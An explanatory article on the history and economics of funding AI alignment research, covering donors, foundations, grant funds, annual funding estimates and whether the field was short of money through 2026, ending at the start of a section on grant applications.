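# Paying for AI alignment research: grants, technical consulting and fundraising from wealthy donors

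## How alignment research has been paid for since 2000

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much ordinary machine learning serves that aim, but the term mostly refers to work by people who worry that a very capable AI system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Governance work deals with rules and policy for AI. Funders tend to group both as "AI safety" and pay for them from one budget, so most historical funding totals cover governance as well as alignment.

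Six kinds of funder have paid for alignment research. Individual donors give their own money, from a hundred dollars a month to a windfall. Foundations give out a rich family's money and employ grantmakers to find and judge recipients. Regrantors are people who make grants on their own judgement from a budget a donor gives them. Governments pay through research councils such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and, since 2023, through their own AI institutes. Universities pay professors and doctoral students, though foundations often fund the university groups that work on alignment. AI companies employ alignment researchers and occasionally make grants to outsiders.

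### Two institutes and their donors

The oldest organisation in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and shifted its focus to the dangers of AI in about 2005. It was not part of a university and relied on donations from individuals. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studied long-run risks to humanity, including AI.

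*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 dated events with a commentary, lists only a handful of events from 2005 to 2012, all of them the founding of an organisation rather than a grant. This is partly because public grants databases don't record gifts such as a few hundred dollars from a sympathetic reader, but the sums were also small. An early count, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines (the risk that they end humanity or permanently ruin its future). The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and FHI. The two institutes split it about evenly, and FHI did little technical work, so spending on research explicitly aimed at alignment was probably around a million dollars that year.

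### The first large gifts

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought concern about AI to a much wider public. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter. That same year Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of the field's funders updated in January 2025, lists the gift among the largest from individuals.

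Much of the money from FLI's grant programme went to academics, and it reached their research slowly because a grant usually takes several months to get through a university's offices. AI Impacts therefore assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that assumption, the field's spending doubled to $3.28 million in 2015, mostly because of growth at MIRI and the first researchers at companies, and doubled again to $6.56 million in 2016, when grantees began spending FLI's money. By then, more than fifty organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety.

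Some of the recorded growth in 2016 came from researchers moving to better-paid jobs. Several key researchers left the nonprofits for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and AI Impacts estimated that a company researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. When someone moved from a thinly funded nonprofit to OpenAI, their recorded cost could rise roughly tenfold even if they did much the same work.

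FLI's grants also ended together, a pattern that would matter again later. The academic grants supporting FLI's recipients and FHI were due to run out in 2018, and AI Impacts was already warning of a possible sharp drop in funding in early 2017. A one-off gift can bring a group of people into a field and then leave them all looking for money at the same time.

### Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Their foundation, Good Ventures, worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the partnership grew into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The couple supply most of the money, and the organisation's staff recommend where it should go.

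A late-2025 Forbes India profile of Tuna says the couple choose causes by asking how many people a problem affects, how many others already work on it, and whether a donor could make headway. These are the usual tests of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others the most. A possible catastrophe that only two small institutes were working on would have counted as very neglected.

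*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety as $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The 2015 figure is close to the $1 million that, according to Forbes India, the couple behind Open Philanthropy gave to FLI around that time. The 2016 figure is identical to AI Impacts' total for the entire field that year. This looks like a mistake, but the two figures could both be correct because AI Impacts tried to count money when researchers spent it rather than when a donor awarded it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), for example, opened at Berkeley in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy to cover two years.

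Most of the jump in 2017 came from one grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant was for general support, meaning OpenAI could spend it on anything within its mission. Without it, the year's total is $13.2 million, still double the year before. Governance also received an unusually large grant in 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

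McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent about $336 million on AI safety, or about 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. The median grant was about $257,000, which might pay for one or two people for a year. The mean was $1.67 million, because most of the money went to established organisations in very large grants. In 2023, for example, the research group Epoch received $6.9 million and the Center for AI Safety $4.0 million, while a research training programme at the company Conjecture received $245,000.

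Most recipients did not get their grants by applying. Open Philanthropy's staff usually find grants through their own research, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders. This approach helps organisations with a reputation much more than unknown individuals, and the funds that opened from 2017 onwards partly filled that gap.

### Funds for smaller projects

*Timeline of AI safety* connects the rise in cryptocurrency prices in 2017 with a run of gifts to MIRI from people it had made rich. In the same year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began funding a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In 2019 he became the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has since given mostly to work on existential risk from AI. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and their evaluation,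 part-time recommenders judge the proposals, and the donors pay.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also began in 2017, as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It pooled donations from the public and made small grants, historically between $5,000 and $200,000. Many went to individuals who wanted to retrain, change career or do research without an employer. In 2022, about half of the fund's income came directly from small donors and another 40% came from Open Philanthropy, which distributed a billionaire's money.

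Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who ran the LTFF, published its accounts for the eleven months from May 2023 to March 2024. The fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants, or about $38,000 each. McAleese's median for its AI safety grants is lower, at $25,000. His figures for the three long-lived funds show how differently they operated:

| Funder | Main source of money | Median AI safety grant | Mean AI safety grant | AI safety grants in 2023 |
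|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz and Tuna | $257,000 | $1.67 million | about $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $100,000 | $274,000 | about $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small donors and Open Philanthropy | $25,000 | no figure | about $4.3 million |

The LTFF's 2023 figure is less certain than the others because it relies on McAleese's estimate that about two-thirds of the fund's grants, which totaled $6.67 million, concerned AI.

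### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, opened the FTX Future Fund. McAleese counts about $20 million that the fund gave to AI safety between February and June, and estimates that the total reached about $32 million by August. By comparison, the LTFF had spent roughly $10 million on AI safety since 2017.

The recipients varied widely. Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit, got $5 million. Lionel Levine, a professor at Cornell, got $1.5 million for alignment theory, a summer programme for students got $490,000, and the organisers of a prize at a computer vision conference got $30,000. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records a grant of $6.6 million in July 2022 to Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory in Berkeley, which also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year.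 McAleese puts the fund's acceptance rate at 4%, but many people in the field expected far more money to follow and planned accordingly.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund closed that month, unable to pay the outstanding grants it had approved. People who had left a job or hired an assistant because they were promised a grant had to find the money elsewhere or stop their work. McAleese warns that his $32 million figure may be too high because he worked from the fund's published list and could not tell how many of those grants were paid. The *Genealogy* links only $18.7 million to named recipients.

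Recipients who had already been paid worried instead that they might have to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and payments made up to two years before it if a court treats them as fraudulent transfers. The Future Fund existed for only nine months, so all its grants fell within the longer window. McAleese notes that many recipients of donations made after 11 August did have to return them. A careful recipient would leave the money unspent until the legal process was over, so the collapse could also delay research that had already been funded.

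Competition for the remaining money also grew, because the new people the Future Fund had drawn into the field now turned to the LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy, alongside everyone who would have applied to those funders anyway. The LTFF received 825 applications in the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues report on, and accepted 159 of them, or 19.3%. That rate by itself is little evidence of the crash's effect, because McAleese gives acceptance rates of 19% and 54% for two LTFF rounds in 2021, when money was plentiful.

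The totals are somewhat better evidence that less money was available. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated from its figures that grants for long-term causes were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Those causes include pandemics and other risks as well as AI, and the data omit several funders, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Tallinn offset part of the decline through SFF, whose $30 million for AI safety in 2023 was more than half of McAleese's total for its grants to the field since 2019.

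### Governments and companies begin to pay

In 2023 money also began to come from governments and AI companies. The British government announced £100 million in April for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. NSF set aside $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for research on safe learning systems, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. In October the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, mainly for testing models and probing them for failures. In December OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, open to academics, students, nonprofits and independent researchers.

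This money was not equally available to all researchers. The British taskforce's budget covered work that a government body had chosen, including international coordination and regulation, and little of it was open to people with their own proposals. NSF accepted proposals only from universities and US nonprofits, which excluded researchers without an institution. OpenAI's grants were the most open of the four, but they came from a company whose products the research concerned.

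### What the field received in a year

McAleese estimated annual funding by adding up the AI safety grants listed in the public databases of Open Philanthropy and the other main funds. Since Open Philanthropy also gave to the LTFF, he subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid double counting. He included only work on risks from advanced AI, especially existential risk, and left out research on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

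He counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it was awarded, so the totals vary sharply from year to year. For example, all of CHAI's $11 million over five years is counted in 2021. Across the whole period, he finds an average rise of about $13 million a year. The table shows his figures beside the earlier estimates he cites.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of organisations with an explicit AI safety aim (AI Impacts) |
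| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $9 million to $10.5 million | AI Impacts' forecast was $10.5 million; McAleese cites the work for about $9 million |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending by effective altruists, as estimated by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | The range in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF only, added from McAleese's figures |
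| 2024 | $111.2 million | McAleese's total over nine sources |

Most of the $31 million difference between the last two rows comes from sources that the 2023 row leaves out. In McAleese's 2024 breakdown, Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million, SFF for $13.2 million and the LTFF for $4 million. Their total of $80.8 million is almost exactly the same as in 2023. The other $30 million came from NSF ($10 million), OpenAI's grants ($9.9 million), FLI (an uncertain $5 million), the companies' AI Safety Fund ($3 million) and a few smaller sources. Funding from the field's core philanthropic funders therefore barely changed between 2023 and 2024, while interest in AI was growing rapidly.

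His chart by year also leaves out academic grants, most individual gifts and everything that AI companies spend on their own staff, which he estimated separately. For the companies, he guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, multiplied by typical salaries, and doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. This gave $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. He suspects the estimate is too low, because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

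His best guess was that universities contributed about $1 million a year beyond what foundations and NSF paid, but his range was $220,000 to $64 million. The range is so wide because estimates drop from tens of millions of dollars to almost nothing if they leave out general work on robust or transparent machine learning and count only self-described AI safety researchers.

The largest gift is missing from the chart as well. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency with a nominal value of $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety. Nobody could have sold that much of a thinly traded coin at its quoted price, and one of McAleese's readers supposed that FLI might realise about half. Donations can take years to reach researchers. Even if FLI realised only half the nominal value, its grants in 2024 were far smaller, at roughly $5 million by McAleese's estimate.

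The same reader had projected $189 million for 2024, counting $30 million for the companies' own teams and $20 million for the British taskforce, and assuming that Open Philanthropy and FLI would give far more than they did. The *Genealogy* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants at about $28 million, less than half of McAleese's figure, because it counts only technical safety. That dataset also has gaps. It finds barely $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, although McAleese lists a single $2.6 million interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI in 2023. These numbers are good for orders of magnitude and for comparing funders, but a change of $10 million from one year to the next could easily be due to bookkeeping.

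### Few donors behind many funds

In 2024 Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of McAleese's total, and together with SFF it supplied 69%. Those shares rise to 72% and 87% if only philanthropy is counted, without government and company programmes. Either way, most of the money came from three people, Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn.

Even these shares understate the dependence, because the same donors also funded other grantmakers. Open Philanthropy was paying for a good part of the LTFF and a quarter of NSF's programme. Tallinn was the main backer of both SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which set out to distribute $5 million in its first round. Applying to five funders in 2023 had some value because evaluators disagree, but it did not give an applicant five independent sources of money.

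Because funding was concentrated among a few donors, the field's income depended on the decisions of individuals. SFF's grants for AI safety fell from about $30 million in 2023 to $13.2 million in 2024. That drop of nearly $17 million was larger than the whole field's average yearly growth, but Open Philanthropy's grants happened to rise by about the same amount, which kept the drop from showing in the total. Among recipients, Redwood Research saw its support from Open Philanthropy fall from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, by which time FTX, its other large donor of 2022, no longer existed.

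### The researcher who lives on grants

At the end of 2016, there were only about a dozen jobs in the world for someone who wanted to do alignment research without getting a doctorate first. AI Impacts counted seven research fellows at MIRI (then the only nonprofit doing technical alignment work), three or four full-time equivalents at DeepMind, and perhaps one each at OpenAI and Google Brain.

The LTFF's small grants offered a way round this, and over the next few years a recognisable career path formed around them. Newcomers would go through a training programme such as AI Safety Camp or SERI MATS, which pairs participants with an experienced researcher for a few months, and then apply to the LTFF for money to continue on their own. This gave the fund a cheap way to judge new researchers, since $25,000 would let it see someone's work before any organisation had to hire them. The grant was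 often the only offer a researcher had. SERI MATS took about 60 of its 460 applicants in the summer of 2023, and the members of each such group all finished training and began looking for work or funding at the same time.

The grants did not last long. At the $100,000 yearly salary McAleese uses for a researcher, the LTFF's median grant pays for three months and the $38,000 average for four and a half. Many recipients lived on less, but anyone who relied on these grants still had to reapply often. The number of people funded this way is harder to establish. If two-thirds of the 141 grants that Zhang and colleagues report went to AI safety, the share McAleese estimates for the fund's 2023 grants, then the fund made about ninety AI safety grants in eleven months, and some of those paid for courses, small teams or travel.

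The sums have since grown several-fold: *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has Coefficient Giving alone at about $400 million for 2025.

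## Working out whether money is what is scarce

A field is funding-constrained if more money alone would produce more worthwhile research. One way to test this is to imagine giving a funder another million dollars. If its staff would spend it on good proposals that they now reject or delay, the funder is short of money. If they would leave it in the bank or spend it on work they think is poor, the funder is short of something else.

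Whether money is scarce depends on the value of the next million dollars, which can be worth far less than the average million. A fund may do excellent work with $10 million and have no good use for an eleventh million. Scarcity also has to be judged for a specific funder, because one fund can run out of money while another struggles to spend what it has.

SFF nearly ran the test in public in late 2024, when it listed the organisations that would have received more if its round had given out another $5 million or $10 million. Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (2024), warned that the list was not very reliable, because he and the round's other recommenders had put less effort into judging where the extra money should go. Outsiders usually don't get even this much information and have to infer the answer from how funders behave.

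A funder short of grantmaking capacity has money, but its staff cannot find, assess and fund proposals fast enough to spend it. Outsiders see slow replies, closed application forms and a preference for large grants to familiar organisations. The funder prefers large grants because checking one of $1 million may take little more work than checking one of $10,000. More donations would not speed up this work, but hiring grantmakers would help, as would passing the money to someone with time to spend it.

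When people worth funding are scarce, a funder's staff have time and money but still reject most applications because they aren't good enough. The funder ends a round with money left over. It advertises for applicants, pays for courses and takes chances on beginners.

A field can have enough researchers but too few organisations able to employ them. The signs are trained people applying for grants to work alone, and research groups turning away good candidates because nobody has time to supervise them. Training programmes can make this shortage worse if they grow faster than employers do. MATS, the successor to SERI MATS, began with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so there is no lack of interest in the work. Money helps with a shortage of employers only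 once someone has agreed to found and run an organisation.

### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on an LTFF grant, published *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. He wrote that for several years grantmakers had mostly told him they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF had too little money for the grants it wanted to make. Wentworth, who was not a grantmaker, was passing on casual conversations and didn't know whether the shortage would last.

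He concluded that donors who had held back because the field had enough money should now give. Earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) looked more useful to him than before. Grants to train beginners looked less useful, since the field could no longer pay all the people it already had. He also thought applicants might do better by asking for less.

The LTFF's own accounts support him. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on sixteen months of grants, put its reserves on 3 July at just under $1 million. The fund had been spending about $1 million a month, so it had enough money for roughly four weeks. It had already raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, after FTX collapsed, and by its own scores 28% of the grants it made earlier that year would not have met the new bar. It then put on hold about 40% of the grants that did meet the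 higher bar.

By the marginal test, money was clearly scarce. Another million dollars would have gone to proposals that the fund's managers had already read and liked, and at an average of $38,000 it would have paid for about 26 of them. Applicants may not have known that their grants were on hold. A reader commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report had just talked to one who didn't, and asked whether the fund had told the people affected.

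Replies to Wentworth's post suggest that money may not be the main constraint in the rest of the field. One commenter had asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference what held them back, and they said it was a lack of qualified grantmakers. Another had heard that rich people were approaching AI safety professors, who had no good way to spend the money.

A third commenter compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, and the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. Open Philanthropy made fewer than half as many grants with roughly fourteen times the money. The commenter concluded that funds may be limited less by money than by how many grants their staff can process.

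That explanation fits Open Philanthropy, but the numbers can't prove it, because a funder that preferred to make large grants to established laboratories would produce the same pattern. The numbers are even weaker evidence that it applies to the LTFF. Its managers apparently worked part-time, which limits how much they can read, but they had approved more grants than they could pay for.

One reply objected that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar after the FTX collapse and had cited the smaller total pool of money, as a funder would if money were the limit. This is a fair point, though Open Philanthropy's budget reflected a decision by very rich donors about how fast to spend. Its staff could have been overworked while its donors were cautious about spending. Open Philanthropy also offered to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave the LTFF, up to $3.5 million, which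 let it fund grants that someone else had already evaluated.

The commenter with the grant figures came to think that money was scarcer for individuals and small projects than for organisations. Another suggested that the divide was instead between applicants grantmakers knew and those they didn't. These two explanations are hard to separate because organisations publish more and hold events, so grantmakers are more likely to have heard of them.

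Someone from FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, said that FAR could definitely use more money but would still rather hire a strong researcher than have the same person earn to give and donate to it. The commenter added that the gap had narrowed, and that donating might now be the better choice for someone with high earning power and a poor fit for research. They also admitted that FAR could manage its cash better. At the time, money market funds paid about 5%, while some organisations kept their reserves in accounts that paid nothing. Moving $1 million from such an account to a money market fund would earn about $50,000 a year, more than the LTFF's average grant.

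### What acceptance rates leave out

Acceptance rates are poor evidence of how scarce money is or how good the applicants are, though people often use them to judge both. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections, which are proposals that managers turn down without a full evaluation. The two rates imply that about a quarter of applications were desk-rejected. Excluding these raises the published rate by about a third, with no change in what the fund supports.

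Even the number of applications can be uncertain. Bergal and colleagues report averages of 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the sixteen months. An acceptance rate of 37.4% would mean about 440 grants, but the fund paid 327. They probably calculated the rate on a smaller number, perhaps leaving out undecided or withdrawn applications.

Over the next eleven months the fund accepted 19.3% of applications, about half the earlier rate. It still received roughly 75 applications a month, much as before, but its total payments fell from about $760,000 a month to $490,000. Because applications held steady while payments fell, lack of money is a likely cause of the drop in the acceptance rate. The lower rate alone could equally have been due to worse proposals.

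In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new public platform for finding and funding AI safety projects, finished its first round, paid for by one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. The round had $1 million and the average grant was $30,303, so it could afford only 33 grants, and the rate would have been the same even if all 581 proposals had been brilliant. The low rate therefore doesn't show that applicants had become several times worse since 2022.

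*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that reviewers in the same round screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among the endorsed, 58 projects were endorsed but got no money from the round. Funding all of them at the round's average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million. Some of those projects may have found money elsewhere, and an endorsement is not quite a decision to fund.

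Two wider programmes had nearly the same rate for other reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, including AI safety. Its careers fund paid for 28 of 474 applicants, or 5.9%, but spent $13 million instead of the planned $5 million or so because of the volume and quality of the proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a blogger's grant programme that funds work on many subjects, and reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%. It attributes the rejection of good ideas partly to lack of money, but also to conflicts of interest and to evaluators who could not look closely enough to feel comfortable. Judging whether money was short therefore requires knowing how many proposals cleared the bar but went unfunded, and whether the budget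 could grow.

### The sums of 2025 and 2026

The amounts involved have changed enormously since Wentworth wrote. The table gives the estimates from the 1 November 2026 edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The last column shows whether people can apply to the funder without waiting for a call on a particular subject.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
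| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion | No, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit with several causes | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100 million | No |
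| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | none | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15 million | $40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10 million | $20 million | No |
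| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | almost none | $11 million | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | Public platform with regrantors | $6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the LTFF | $1.2 million | $4 million | Yes |

These add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The totals count some money twice, for example when Coefficient supports BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants, and the 2026 column is partly a forecast.

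According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone. The bulletin's higher figure for 2025 comes from adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly.

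The $1 billion figure has also changed meaning over the year. When Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in the spring, it was allocating around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together, and the bulletin's profile still describes the sum as money for catastrophic risks. By September, Coefficient expected its AI giving alone to pass $1 billion, and it had separately committed over $150 million to biosecurity. As recently as March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

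A commitment of $1 billion does not mean that $1 billion will be spent that year. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch covers three. The difference between commitments and annual spending may also explain why Coefficient's totals don't quite fit together. Berger forecast $2 billion for all causes in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and The Next Web attributes roughly half of it to a one-off allocation for global health charities. If everyone were counting the same way, the other half could not cover over $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity, let alone animal welfare.

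Comparing tallies by different people exaggerates the growth in funding. McAleese's figure of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024 is well under half of what Coefficient now reports for that year. By Coefficient's own figures, its AI commitments doubled in 2025 and are set to roughly triple in 2026. Its technical safety commitments grew faster than the rest in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million.

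Several other rows are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its "AI resilience" grants by 1 November, and the label includes biological defences, cybersecurity and effects on young people. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum, and its causes include animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from its three AI safety calls of 2026. A more cautious total would count only Coefficient's forecast, the $63 million SFF has recommended, the $60 million Astralis said it had mobilised by August, and what BlueDot and Manifund had given by November. That comes to about $1.14 billion, still twice the 2025 total.

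### Who still goes short

In December 2024 Todd listed work that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding or did not fully fund. The list included many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the US, political campaigns, MIRI and other organisations of the rationality community, and most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and reason about them. He guessed that many of these groups had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money available. He estimated that in SFF's round they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as they otherwise would have.

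A second funder with different rules would have helped some people and organisations much more than another million dollars for Open Philanthropy. Some foreign think tanks did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had judged agent foundations research to be below its bar for funding, and it lacked the staff to look at many individuals or new organisations that needed less than $250,000.

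The LTFF, which had specialised in funding independent researchers, closed in August 2026, even though the field's money was growing several-fold that year. It had made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database shows only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work. The fund still had about $3.7 million to pass on.

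Beginners now have a replacement in BlueDot, which had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, almost all of them that year. The average grant is about $7,200, less than a month's pay at the $100,000 salary McAleese uses, although BlueDot's grants for changing career can reach $200,000. Independent researchers who need steady support for a second or third year are in a harder position. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform's April 2026 announcement, described many small projects and independent researchers who fall below the big funders' thresholds or outside their networks. Outsiders could not tell whether a given project already had all its money or needed $30,000 to survive another quarter.

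People whom grantmakers do not already know can apply for only a small part of the funding. Funders that take general applications account for about $142 million of the $1.85 billion in the table, or 8%. Coefficient's open calls add to that, but most other large funders find recipients through their own research.

Whether money is scarce for foundational theory now depends heavily on who proposes the work. Theorists with a strong reputation face little shortage, while one working alone on agent foundations still has few places to apply. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob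 Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, it also approved $10 million to help him establish an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Policy-adjacent work faces obstacles that money does not remove. In SFF's 2026 round, evaluators recommended some applications that the company running the process then declined to forward for funding, as its chief executive acknowledged in September. Lack of money was not the reason, since the round recommended $63 million in total, against an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

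Groups outside the US are better off than when Todd wrote. Astralis planned to reach about $100 million in 2026 for work centred on Europe and Asia, and Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through GTR. But Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, so the gain goes mainly to groups it already knows. Open calls in Europe remain small. European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and a record 325 proposals, or about €7,400 per proposal. That fund covers AI's effects on society broadly, so its applicants only partly overlap with those seeking money for alignment research.

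### Whether the field is short of money now

The best argument that money is scarce comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 Berger wrote that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its areas. Its technical safety team had concluded in early 2025 that progress was limited mainly by funding and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful research directions. In September Coefficient still expected to refuse many proposals, including good ones. Researchers can also spend a lot more on computing without recruiting or supervising new staff, which was much less true when alignment research was a few people doing theory.

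In recent grant rounds, funders found more good work than they had expected. SFF recommended more than twice the top of its estimate, Coefficient spent over twice what it had planned on its careers call, and grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed more than its donor could pay for. The SFF and Coefficient rounds are evidence that good proposals were plentiful, but not that money was scarce, because SFF's donors and Coefficient had the extra money when they wanted it.

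On the other side, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer would usually leave that money unspent. By the bulletin's count, Coefficient has 43 grants staff on teams focused on AI, or about $23 million of this year's commitments per person.

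These claims deserve some scepticism, since a recruiting organisation has reason to call its vacancies important, just as a research group has reason to say it needs money. Coefficient's behaviour is better evidence. It has shortened its investigations and cut the number of approvals a grant usually needs, and its grantmakers have been encouraging grantees to come back with bigger plans. In 2023, by contrast, Wentworth was suggesting that applicants ask for less. Some of the organisations that were short of money then are now visibly richer. FAR AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

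The extra research might also not be worth having. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that $100 billion a year of government money would fill the field with projects that were about alignment only in name. The people running them would soon be the majority, set the standard for good work and direct the next round of grants. Medicine can survive this because clinical trials eventually expose a useless drug, but alignment has no comparable check. Others replied that machine learning is huge and largely publicly funded but still makes progress, partly because its experiments give quick feedback and its top conferences reject most papers. The worry is therefore strongest for theory and weakest for experimental work such as interpretability. The commenter's figure is far above anything in the table, but rapid growth with too few evaluators creates a milder version of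 the same risk.

On balance, the field was not funding-constrained in autumn 2026 in the way the LTFF was in July 2023. The large gifts expected from Anthropic's founders and staff would widen the gap between the money available and the people to direct it. Some kinds of work remain short of money, though, and for them the choice of funder matters more than the size of the gift. A million dollars given to Coefficient would add 0.1% to its AI commitments for the year and wait for the same staff to direct it. The same million given to grantmaking.ai in July would have doubled its round and paid for 33 of the 58 projects its reviewers had already endorsed.

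## Applying for grants and living on them

A grant applicant first has to decide who will legally receive the money. Some funders pay individuals directly, but others pay only charities and companies. A researcher who has neither needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for other people's projects.

### Who holds the money

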